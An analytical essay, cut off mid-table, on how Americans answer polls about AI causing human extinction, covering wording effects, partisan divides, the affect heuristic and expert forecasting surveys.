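Some people cite these polls as a sign that ordinary people recognise the danger, and some sceptics cite them as a sign that fear has spread. Both groups assume that the answers reflect what people actually believe. Whether they do depends on how deep and stable the worry is.

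### One question, asked since 2023

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The first two polls in the table, YouGov (2023) from April and YouGov (2023) from November, had 20,810 and 1,989 respondents. Most of the later ones had about 1,100. The figure for late 2024 comes from a summary by MarketingProfs, a marketing publication. Both figures for 2025 come from YouGov (2025), and the latest comes from YouGov's *AI* (2026).

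| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| April 2026 | 45% |

A poll of 1,100 people has a margin of error of about 4 points, so two such polls have to differ by 5 or 6 points before the difference is unlikely to be chance. Worry fell from 46 to 36 percent over twenty months and then rose back to 45 percent, and both changes are large enough. The first poll came less than two weeks after a widely reported open letter called for a pause in AI development, so worry may have fallen partly because that publicity wore off.

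The share who were "very concerned" changed less, from 19 percent in April 2023 to 18 percent that November, 16 percent in June 2025 and 18 percent in April 2026. The share who were "not sure" rose from 11 percent in November 2023 to 18 percent in April 2026. Excluding people who were not sure, 53 percent were concerned in April 2023, 48 percent in November 2023 and 54 percent in April 2026.

The recovery coincided with a worsening opinion of AI in general. In December 2024, 34 percent of Americans told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative, compared with 47 percent in June 2025 and 46 percent in April 2026. Some people may say they are worried about extinction partly because they dislike AI for other reasons.

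General concern about AI, which has been tracked for longer, rose at a different time. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 37 percent of Americans felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in 2021, and 38 percent in 2022. The share jumped to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since, even as worry about extinction dipped. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that general concern is still rising among young adults and links it to jobs.

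The share of people who worry about extinction can stay the same between two polls even if many individuals change their minds. This would happen if a tenth of the population stopped worrying and another tenth started. A pollster would have to ask the same people twice, several months apart, to find out how often such changes occur.

### The split between liberals and conservatives

The national figure also combines different trends among liberals and conservatives. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

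Other polls show a similar split between the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. The split seems to be recent. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45 percent of Republicans, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

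Politics is a more likely cause of this change than dread or unfamiliarity. AI is as new, uncontrollable and potentially deadly for conservatives as for liberals, so worry based on those traits should have risen in both groups or in neither. President Trump has made AI development a priority and dismissed warnings about human extinction, which gives his supporters a reason to discount the danger and his opponents a reason to take it seriously. Liberals may also have found the warnings more convincing. Either way, the change suggests that people weren't answering at random, since random answers would not have shifted so much in one political group and stayed the same in the other.

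### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, joined Elon Musk in calling for slower development of advanced AI. Several polls followed within weeks, and some of their figures were far higher than YouGov's.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll of 2,064 adults for Politico. Seventeen percent called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Most respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people,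 but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC on the pace of development and what the government should do.

The table shows the main results alongside two from earlier in the year. One is from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which reports the magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters.

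| Poll | Date in 2026 | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| Politico | 13 to 15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
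| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

In the first four rows, the share rises as the claim gets weaker. Voters who agree with the first claim have to think extinction is likely. Those who agree with the fourth only have to be somewhat concerned about a threat to survival that "could potentially" arise, and such a threat might not kill anyone. But the two weakest of these claims also come from polls taken after the September warnings, so the order alone doesn't show how much of the rise is due to the wording and how much to the news.

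Part of the 28-point gap between YouGov and Quinnipiac comes from people without an opinion. In the YouGov poll, 18 percent chose "not sure", while only about 2 percent gave no answer in the Quinnipiac poll. Among those who took a side, 54 percent were concerned in the YouGov poll and 74 percent in the Quinnipiac poll, so the gap shrinks to about 20 points. This assumes that the unsure would have split like everyone else.

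An older result suggests that wording can explain the rest. In a 2023 poll, 76 percent of American voters said that AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race, about 30 points above YouGov's figure for the same year. The gap between soft and hard wording was therefore as large in 2023, before the warnings of September 2026, as it is now. The comparison is rough, because the 2023 poll asked voters what they believed, while Quinnipiac asked all adults about their concern. The 2023 poll is also another sign of the political change, since 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans agreed then. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters.

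The warnings had little effect on how Americans expect AI to change their own lives. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September the figure was 53 percent. Worry about extinction is a different question and could still have risen, and the YouGov article on party differences described concern about AI as rising quickly. But the 73 percent figure is not evidence of a surge. It probably reflects mainly the wording of the question, with the warnings adding at most a few points. Repeating the YouGov question with a new national sample would be a much better test.

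No pollster appears to have asked about extinction again as of early December, so nobody knows whether any increase has lasted. The AP-NORC poll, the latest of the group, found that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but people can hold that view without expecting a catastrophe. Worry fell by only 3 points in the seven months after April 2023, and a decline at that pace would still be too small by December to detect with an ordinary poll, which has a 4-point margin of error.

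### What a question about concern measures

YouGov's question has a well-known ambiguity. When saying how worried they are, some respondents may take into account how likely they think the end of the human race is, while others may respond mainly to how terrible it would be. The phrase "the possibility that" adds to the ambiguity because it prompts people to imagine the event without judging its likelihood.

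The objection is sound, but it can't explain most of the answers. If people considered only how bad extinction would be, nearly everyone would be very concerned. In April 2026, only 18 percent were, while 38 percent were not very concerned or not concerned at all. Most of that 38 percent presumably think extinction from AI is unlikely, not that it would be a minor problem. So the answers reflect likelihood to some degree, though nobody can recover a probability from them.

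Asking directly about likelihood avoids the ambiguity. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction. It estimated that 9 percent of adults considered this at least moderately likely within ten years and 22 percent within fifty. Both figures are far below the 46 percent who told YouGov that spring they were concerned.

Answers to likelihood questions also depend on the wording. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 44 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race, twice Rethink Priorities' figure for fifty years. YouGov set no deadline, and "somewhat likely" is probably easier to agree with than Rethink Priorities' "moderately likely". The 44 percent is almost equal to the share who were concerned, so asking about likelihood instead of concern doesn't always lower the figure. Setting a deadline and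 using a stronger word for the probability seem to matter at least as much.

Surveys get a lower figure still when they ask people to compare threats. Rethink Priorities estimated that in 2023 only 4 percent of American adults would pick AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, fewer than for any of the four other threats on its list and far below the 42 percent for nuclear war. This is consistent with the higher figures, such as the almost half who said AI concerned them, because someone can think AI is a serious danger and nuclear war a greater one.

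### Whether extinction comes to mind, and where it ranks

When pollsters let people name their own worries about AI, the answers are mostly about things that have already gone wrong. Civiqs (2025), a polling firm, found that two thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe, and the main reason they gave in their own words was that it produces inaccurate information. In YouGov's open-ended interviews, conducted by an AI, 32 percent of respondents talked about corporate responsibility, including profit motives and the need for companies to be open about what their systems can do. Another common subject was whether AI would support human relationships or replace them.

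As with the AI researchers' open answers, this shows that extinction isn't prominent in most people's thinking about AI. People who say they are concerned may still mean it.

Extinction also ranks low when pollsters name specific worries for people to respond to. In April 2026, YouGov asked about fifteen possible effects of AI, and then separately about the end of the human race. The table shows some of the results.

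| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
| Political propaganda | 56% | 74% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Reinforcement of social biases | 37% | 65% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 45% |

Fewer respondents were very concerned about extinction than about any of the fifteen other outcomes. Twice as many were very concerned about social biases, the next lowest. Hardly anyone can think that biases are worse than extinction, so respondents must have been weighing how likely each outcome was, or how close it seemed.

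Polls find similar levels of concern about human extinction whether they ask about AI or about technology in general. In March 2026, YouGov found that 84 percent of respondents were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, and 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The later figure for extinction from AI was only 4 points higher than that 41 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Some respondents to the general question may have been thinking of AI, and others of nuclear weapons. But the similarity suggests that part of the worry people report about AI is a broader unease about where technology is going.

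Eighty percent of people were concerned about a decline in human oversight (second row of the table), which is closer to loss of control than to deepfakes or lost jobs. Most people probably take this to mean machines deciding about loans, medical treatment or military strikes, not a permanent loss of control over humanity's future. Still, people who have never thought about extinction may firmly believe that humans should stay in charge, which would make warnings about losing control easier for them to accept.

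Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Some of the 73 percent who were concerned about human survival may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments using AI. An attack on that scale would still be an AI catastrophe, but most safety researchers who warn about loss of control are describing something else.

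### Votes and everyday use

The Argument's poll gives the clearest evidence that the worry has little political weight. Twenty-seven percent of voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent of voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI as a top issue.

If 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely and 25 percent thought so but did not rank AI highly, only about 2 percent both thought it likely and ranked AI highly. That is roughly 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely. Among the 73 percent of voters who did not think it likely, between 5 and 6 percent ranked AI highly, or about 4 percent of all voters. Rounding makes these figures approximate, but thinking that AI will probably kill everyone appears to make almost no difference to whether a voter treats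 it as a leading issue.

Voters can worry about AI without ranking it among their top two issues. Those who struggle to pay the rent have good reason to put prices first, and those who think politicians can do nothing about AI may not rank it at all. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. He compared AI with abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* had not shown how strongly voters would react. If he is right, AI could rise quickly in the ranking after a serious accident.

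Support for AI regulation is much broader, but it isn't good evidence of worry about extinction either. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The consultancy Engagious (2026) found that voters supported the six policies it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. People can want safety standards because they worry about fraud, privacy or unreliable products.

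Not everyone who sees a risk wants to pause AI development. In the Politico poll, 63 percent of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, but only 48 percent wanted a pause, so at least 15 percent saw such a risk without choosing one. Some may think the benefits justify the risk, or fear that another country would continue alone.

Worry seems to have little effect on whether people use AI. According to Rutgers, half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI in August 2026, as did 48 percent of daily users. In YouGov's figures, the share of people using AI tools at least weekly rose from 32 percent in June 2025 to 37 percent in April 2026, while concern about extinction also rose slightly.

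However, continuing to use AI is only weak evidence that a person doesn't worry about extinction. Someone who gives up chatbots loses their benefits without measurably reducing the chance of extinction, so even a person convinced that AI will probably kill everyone could sensibly keep using them. Continued use would be stronger evidence against worry about dangers to the user, such as loss of privacy, than against worry about dangers that everyone shares.

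### Whether arguments change people's answers

Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect of warnings in three experiments with more than 10,000 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and measured their concerns. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, without making them less concerned about immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

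The experiments show that a few headlines can raise worry about catastrophe. This doesn't prove that the worry is shallow, because even a thoughtful person has a reason to worry more after learning that well-informed people expect a disaster. To tell a considered change from a passing reaction, researchers would need to know whether it lasts, which they can't learn from answers given soon after people read a headline. YouGov's figures fell after the publicity of early 2023, which suggests that some of the effect wears off.

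The source of a warning also matters. Engagious tested the message that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose companies build the technology, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The result fits the growing gap in YouGov's polls, but a consultancy's message tests can't show that such warnings caused the gap.

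In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans surveyed had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of the respondents in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26 percent thought the warnings were meant to make AI products look more powerful or important. So a fair number of people appear to distrust these leaders in general but still think their alarm is sincere.

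Appeals to extinction did worst in the message tests in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. One would expect them to do better if people already had strong worries about extinction and only needed a chance to express them.

### Shallow agreement or a settled belief

The evidence can be read in two ways. Most people may have no real view about whether AI could cause human extinction, and agree when a pollster suggests it could. Or they may believe it could, but give the matter a low priority because it seems distant or beyond their control.

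Several findings favour the first reading. The share who agree varied from 27 to 73 percent within a few months, depending heavily on the wording. In the XPT, the public's probability estimates also collapsed when the organisers changed how people answered. And when 17 percent told Politico's pollsters that AI was "almost certain" to be able to destroy humanity, it is hard to believe they meant it. In June only 6 percent of voters had ranked AI among their top two issues, so unless priorities changed enormously over the summer, most people who gave this answer did not treat AI as one of the country's most important problems.

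However, people's tendency to agree with whatever a pollster suggests can't explain all of the reported worry. If it did, as many people would have said they were worried about an alien invasion as about AI, but far fewer did. It also doesn't explain why worry rose so much only among liberals. The share who are very concerned has stayed between 16 and 19 percent for three years, even as the total share who are concerned fell and rose.

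Settled belief and shallow agreement probably describe different people. About a fifth to a quarter of American adults seem to hold a fairly stable belief that AI may well end humanity, and nearly all of them give it a low political priority. This estimate rests on the steady share who are very concerned and the similar share who call extinction likely, although nobody has shown that these are the same people. Another group, about a fifth of adults on YouGov's question and about half on Quinnipiac's, agrees when the wording is mild. Most of this group's answers fit shallow agreement better than settled belief.

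The high headline figures are therefore weak evidence for the sceptical argument that the public overestimates the risk. People who are "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen have not given a probability that dread could have inflated. The smaller group who call extinction likely have made a stronger claim. Dread may have contributed to it, but so may politics, a general dislike of AI or the warnings of AI scientists, and existing polls can't separate these causes.

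## Affect and the joint expectation of great benefit and great harm

People who rely on the affect heuristic judge risk and benefit from one overall feeling. Someone who dislikes AI because of deepfakes or job losses may therefore come to think it more likely to kill everyone, without having learned anything about extinction. Someone who enjoys using AI may think extinction less likely for an equally poor reason. If most estimates of AI catastrophe arose in this way, few people would expect both great benefit and great harm from AI, but a large share of AI researchers do.

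### The experiments behind the affect heuristic

In the real world, risk and benefit probably tend to rise together. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) reason that societies would ban anything both dangerous and useless, so the risky activities that remain mostly bring large benefits. But people tend to rate riskier things as less beneficial. They tend to see smoking and food additives as risky and not very useful, and vaccines and antibiotics as useful and safe. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) linked this inverse relation to how much people liked what they were rating.

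Another possible explanation for that result is that people asked about the risk of nuclear power might carefully subtract its benefits and report the balance, and likewise subtract its risks when asked about its benefits. Finucane and colleagues tested this with 54 psychology students in Australia, who rated the risk and benefit of 23 items such as cars and chemical plants. About half had roughly five seconds per rating, with an on-screen countdown, and the others had no time limit. If careful subtraction caused the inverse relation, the relation should have been weaker under time pressure, because students had less time to subtract.

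People's risk and benefit ratings of the same item were more negatively correlated under time pressure, with an average correlation of −0.37 compared with −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07. The groups were small, and when correlations were calculated within each person's own ratings, the difference (−0.45 against −0.33) was only borderline statistically significant. If the result holds for AI, feelings should affect a quick survey answer more than a forecast that someone has worked on for weeks.

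In the second experiment, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading a short text about each. Each text covered either risk or benefit. A text on the safety of nuclear power lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised its average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not discuss benefits. Texts about high benefits lowered the judged risk of all three technologies. Texts that played down the benefits had less effect, and did not raise the judged risk of nuclear power or food preservatives.

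Across the twelve combinations of text and technology, changes in the rating that a text addressed correlated at −0.75 with changes in the other rating. A correlation based on twelve points is imprecise, but *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* describes two well-powered replications that again found a strong negative relation.

Individual responses were much less consistent than the averages. The texts moved the rating they addressed in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved in the direction expected from the affect heuristic 45 percent of the time, stayed the same in 31 percent and moved in the opposite direction in 23 percent. Affect seems to influence the direction of judgments without fully determining them, so even a group that relies on it will include people who see both high risk and high benefit.

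### Hope and fear in the same respondents

People who judge AI purely by feeling should see it either as good and safe or as bad and dangerous. One test of this is ESPAI's general question, in which researchers divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, with human extinction as the example of the worst. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the typical answers of the 2,704 people who responded to the question.

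| Long-run outcome for humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% |
| Fairly good | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Fairly bad | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 9% |

The individual answers show that these averages mostly don't come from two opposed camps, one hopeful and one fearful. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that 68 percent of respondents were net optimists, who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 48 percent of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Among net pessimists, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. About a third of all respondents were therefore net optimists who saw at least a 5 percent chance of something like human extinction.

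AI Impacts concluded that high hopes and dire concerns about AI usually go together. That is true if any probability above zero counts, since 64 percent of respondents gave some weight to both extremes. With a threshold of 5 percent, slightly more than half of the net optimists had no dire concern.

Optimism and fear are related. Among net optimists, 48 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. The figure for the whole sample was 58 percent, which implies about 78 percent among everyone else. Affect could explain part of this difference, but part of it follows from the definition, because putting more weight on extremely bad outcomes makes a person less likely to count as a net optimist.

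A more serious objection is that 5 percent may be a token answer. A cautious person given five boxes may put something in each without having thought about any of them. This probably explains some of the joint answers, but the researchers gave somewhat higher figures when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, with no other boxes to fill. Because the survey's anonymised data are public, someone could check whether the net optimists still answered 5 percent on the direct questions.

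Some researchers' answers do fit the affect heuristic. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which offered the same five outcomes, 11 percent of respondents put all their probability on the two good ones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) suggests that this may show some overconfidence in the benefits of AI. These respondents may have had reasons for their confidence, but theirs are the low risk estimates that look most like the product of a general liking for AI.

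### How expected power raises both extremes

A person might expect both great benefit and great harm from AI because a system would have to be very powerful either to cure most diseases and multiply economic output or to kill everyone. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be that powerful should consider both outcomes unlikely, however much they like or dislike AI.

Suppose two respondents, Ana and Ben, agree about what would happen if AI became vastly more capable than people and what would happen if it did not. They disagree only about how likely AI is to become that capable. In this invented example, Ana thinks the chance is 20 percent and Ben thinks it is 80 percent.

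| Outcome | If AI becomes vastly more capable | If it does not | Ana's answer | Ben's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 40% | 0% | 8% | 32% |
| Fairly good | 20% | 45% | 40% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 10% | 35% | 30% | 15% |
| Fairly bad | 10% | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| Extremely bad | 20% | 0% | 4% | 16% |

Each answer is an average of the first two columns, weighted by the chance of each case. Ana's figure for extremely bad outcomes, for example, is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0 = 4 percent. Ben gives each extreme four times the probability that Ana does, although they like AI equally and both are net optimists. He might seem a pessimist to someone who saw only his 16 percent for extremely bad outcomes, or an enthusiast to someone who saw only his 32 percent for extremely good ones.

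Both respondents consider an extremely good outcome twice as likely as an extremely bad one. This ratio depends on how they think very powerful AI would turn out, while the total probability they give the two extremes (12 percent for Ana and 48 percent for Ben) depends on how likely they think such AI is. A general liking for AI should mainly affect the ratio, so a study of affect in real answers would have to compare people who give the extremes a similar total probability.

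The format of the question works against finding high hopes and high fears together. Since the five shares must add up to 100, anyone who gives extremely good outcomes 90 percent can give extremely bad ones no more than 10. The size of this effect is easy to calculate in the simplest case, where all five shares vary equally from person to person (with variance σ²) and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The total never varies, so its variance is zero:

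5σ² + 20ρσ² = 0, which gives ρ = −1/4

Even if feelings had no influence, the two extremes would then have a correlation of −0.25, so a mildly negative correlation in ESPAI's data would not be evidence of the affect heuristic. The number of people who combine high hopes with serious fears is also more striking than it would be if respondents had rated each outcome separately.

Respondents seem to differ about how powerful AI will become, even though the question tells them to assume that machines can do every task better than people. Grace and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans at all professions two years and thirty years after that point, and the median answers were 10 percent and 60 percent. They asked about the argument that AI doing its own research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median respondent gave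 it a 41 to 60 percent chance of being broadly correct. One respondent could therefore be imagining a somewhat better workforce and another something far beyond human abilities.

Several comparisons fit the idea that expecting AI to be powerful leads people to expect both great benefit and great harm, though none tests it properly. According to AI Impacts, women in the 2023 survey generally expected less extreme outcomes than men in both directions, which a difference in how much they liked AI would not produce. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than others and also gave extinction or disempowerment a higher median probability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Three quarters of the group gave extremely bad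 outcomes more than a 10 percent chance, about twice the share of ESPAI respondents who gave 10 percent or more. But such views are common among people concerned with AI safety, so the forecasters may have learned from that community to expect both early arrival and disaster.

Changes over time fit this explanation less well. Between 2022 and 2023, ESPAI's respondents came to expect high-level machine intelligence 13 years sooner, yet they put slightly less probability on both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Expecting powerful AI sooner is not the same as expecting it to be more powerful, though the two might be expected to go together. The longer trend also fits the affect heuristic poorly. The median probability of extremely good outcomes fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2022, which looks like a loss of enthusiasm. The affect heuristic predicts that the median for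 extremely bad outcomes would then rise, but it stayed at 5 percent.

### Forecasts under rapid and slow progress

LEAP is closer to an experiment because the same people make forecasts for both slow and rapid AI progress. If they judged AI by a single feeling, they should see the more powerful AI as either better and safer or worse and more dangerous.

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected rapid AI progress to bring both more benefit and more harm. In the tenth wave of questions, in June and July 2026, the institute asked about possible benefits. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The experts also expected life expectancy in the United States, now 79 years, to be ten years higher in 2100 with rapid progress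 than with slow progress. With rapid progress, they expected the economies of rich countries to grow by 5 percent a year in 2050, compared with about 2 percent over the past two decades. In the previous wave, they put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress.

These forecasts are compatible because a median forecast of life expectancy describes the middle of the range of possible futures, and a 10 percent chance of disaster barely affects the middle.

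However, medians can't show that the same individuals expected both. At least half of the experts forecast a life expectancy of 95 years or more in the rapid case, and at least half put the probability of a catastrophe at 10 percent or more, but these could be different halves of the panel. ESPAI's individual answers make such a complete split unlikely.

The experts also did not expect rapid progress to improve everything. LEAP's forecasters expected life satisfaction worldwide to be barely higher in 2040, even with rapid progress. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, 73 percent of experts told the Forecasting Research Institute that AI would make Americans better at solving problems over the next twenty years, and 68 percent said it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Finucane and colleagues compare the affect heuristic to the halo effect, in which a good overall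 impression of something makes all its qualities seem good. Someone answering from a single feeling would be unlikely to give such different answers to two questions in a row.

That wave also measured how large an impact people expected AI to have by 2040, separately from whether they expected it to be good. The institute used a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The averages cover people who also took part in the first wave.

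| Group | Average expected level in 2040 | Expect AI to be good for the US overall |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8.06 | 57.5% |
| Superforecasters | 7.89 | 69.8% |
| Public | 7.25 | 42.0% |

The public expected the smallest impact and was the least positive about it. Its estimate for the smaller AI disaster in the ninth wave was about half that of the other two groups, and superforecasters, the most positive group, gave the highest probability. If feelings had determined the answers, the public should have given the highest probability, so low expectations of AI explain its answers better than dislike does.

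Three groups are too few to draw a firm conclusion, and the result may differ for larger disasters. In the XPT, superforecasters gave far lower estimates of the probability of extinction from AI than experts did. If superforecasters also felt more positive about AI than experts did at that time, the affect heuristic could have contributed to the gap.

### Risk and benefit in the German survey

The best evidence that feelings shape judgments of AI comes from the survey of 71 short scenarios about AI in *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024). When each person's ratings were averaged across the scenarios, people who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit. The correlation was −0.64 among the 1,100 members of the public and −0.30 among the 119 experts. Differences in one rating therefore account for about 41 percent of the variation in the other among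 the public, and about 9 percent among the experts.

The survey also asked how positive or negative each development would be, which is close to asking how people feel about it. If this overall evaluation is the only thing that connects risk and benefit, the correlation between them should equal the product of their correlations with the evaluation:

r(risk, benefit) = r(risk, evaluation) × r(benefit, evaluation)

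For the public, the product is −0.75 × 0.87, or −0.65, almost exactly the observed −0.64. For the experts it is −0.42 × 0.71, or −0.30, which also matches the observed value. We would expect this pattern if people answered both questions from a general attitude to AI. Some people may have formed that attitude by thinking about particular risks, not just from a feeling, and then used it to fill in the rest of their answers. Brauner and colleagues suggest that people also want their opinions to be consistent, which would have the same effect.

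The experts' weaker correlation suggests that they judged risk and benefit more separately, but it may have other causes. People who dislike AI seldom make a career of it, so experts probably vary less in how they feel about it. Feelings that everyone in a group shares can't produce much of a correlation, even if they distort every answer. If nearly all AI researchers underestimate the danger because they like their field, comparing them with one another will not reveal it. The sample was also not very select, since Brauner and colleagues recruited it partly through their own contacts, and 62 of the 119 experts described themselves as only well informed or as having basic knowledge of AI.

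The link between risk and benefit may also be weaker for catastrophe than for the scenarios in this survey. Many of those were fairly ordinary, such as AI teaching students or keeping old people company. An AI system can do these tasks well without the power to destroy anything, so expecting AI to be powerful gives respondents little reason to rate both risk and benefit high. Their general attitude to AI can then influence their answers more.

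Some of the scenarios concerned very powerful AI, and people often rated these above average for both risk and benefit. The table gives the ratings for six of them on a scale from −100 to +100, where higher numbers mean more risk or more benefit.

| Scenario: in ten years, AI ... | Public: risk | Public: benefit | Experts: risk | Experts: benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more intelligent than humans | 49 | 5 | 16 | 12 |
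| is ahead of humans in its abilities | 43 | 10 | 10 | 46 |
| learns faster than humans | 35 | 22 | 9 | 44 |
| is omniscient | 38 | 14 | 21 | 29 |
| can optimise itself | 43 | 12 | 30 | 58 |
| can recreate itself | 52 | −13 | 60 | 19 |
| *Average of all 71 scenarios* | 35 | −5 | 19 | 15 |

The public rated four of the six scenarios above average in both risk and usefulness, and the experts rated three that way. Across all 71 scenarios, however, both groups generally saw the scenarios they considered riskier as less useful, with correlations of −0.52 for the public and −0.53 for the experts. Six scenarios are too few to prove much, but they suggest that this inverse relation weakens when people think about how powerful AI might become.

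The survey's risk ratings are also a poor guide to what people think about catastrophe. The public gave "destroys humanity" a risk rating of 42 and the experts gave it 31, well below the 61 and 74 they gave "knows everything about me". Few people can think that losing their privacy would be worse than everyone dying, so respondents, who were rating the risk to themselves, must have taken into account how unlikely they thought the end of humanity was. A strong correlation between such ratings and perceived benefit does not show that affect influences people's estimates of the probability of extinction equally strongly.

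### A habit of expecting drama

A researcher who expects AI to bring enormous benefits yet puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent is not judging AI by a single feeling, though affect may still have influenced the estimate. If the researcher's enthusiasm has influenced it, it has probably lowered the figure, so a sceptic can't use the affect heuristic to argue that the figure is too high.

The sceptic can also argue that some people may be biased towards expecting upheaval of every kind, because they find dramatic futures more interesting or have read a lot about them. They would give high probabilities to both extremes without good reason to think AI will become so powerful. In the invented example, Ben would give the same survey answers whether his 80 percent chance of vastly more capable AI came from careful study or from a taste for science fiction.

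Forecasts on other subjects can help distinguish these possibilities, because a habit of expecting dramatic outcomes should also affect forecasts on subjects other than AI. The XPT's experts showed some sign of this habit. Their forecasts were more dramatic than the superforecasters' for climate technology and every cause of extinction, as well as for AI. They were less accurate than the superforecasters about climate technology but more accurate about AI progress. The habit may therefore have helped some experts forecast AI's abilities, but it could still have led them to exaggerate the chance that AI will kill everyone, which depends on much more than its abilities.

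## Familiarity and whether knowledge lowers concern

People who often use AI are more positive about it than people who avoid it, but there is little evidence that knowing more about AI makes anyone less worried about catastrophe. Among AI researchers, those who know the arguments about its dangers tend to be more worried, though this may be because worried people are more likely to read them.

Familiarity can mean using AI, knowing how engineers build it, or knowing the arguments that it is dangerous. Someone may use a chatbot every day without knowing how it works, or train such models without ever having read an argument that they could escape human control. The classic finding that familiar hazards seem safer mainly concerns everyday exposure, so it does not predict how the other two kinds of familiarity affect concern. In ESPAI, respondents with long experience in the field were somewhat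 less concerned, while those who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very capable machines were more concerned.

### People who use AI

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the best recent figures on AI use. In June and July 2026, the centre asked 1,320 American adults what effect AI would have over the next ten years. Heavy users were those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and light users were those who had used it between once and a few times.

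| Expect a negative effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
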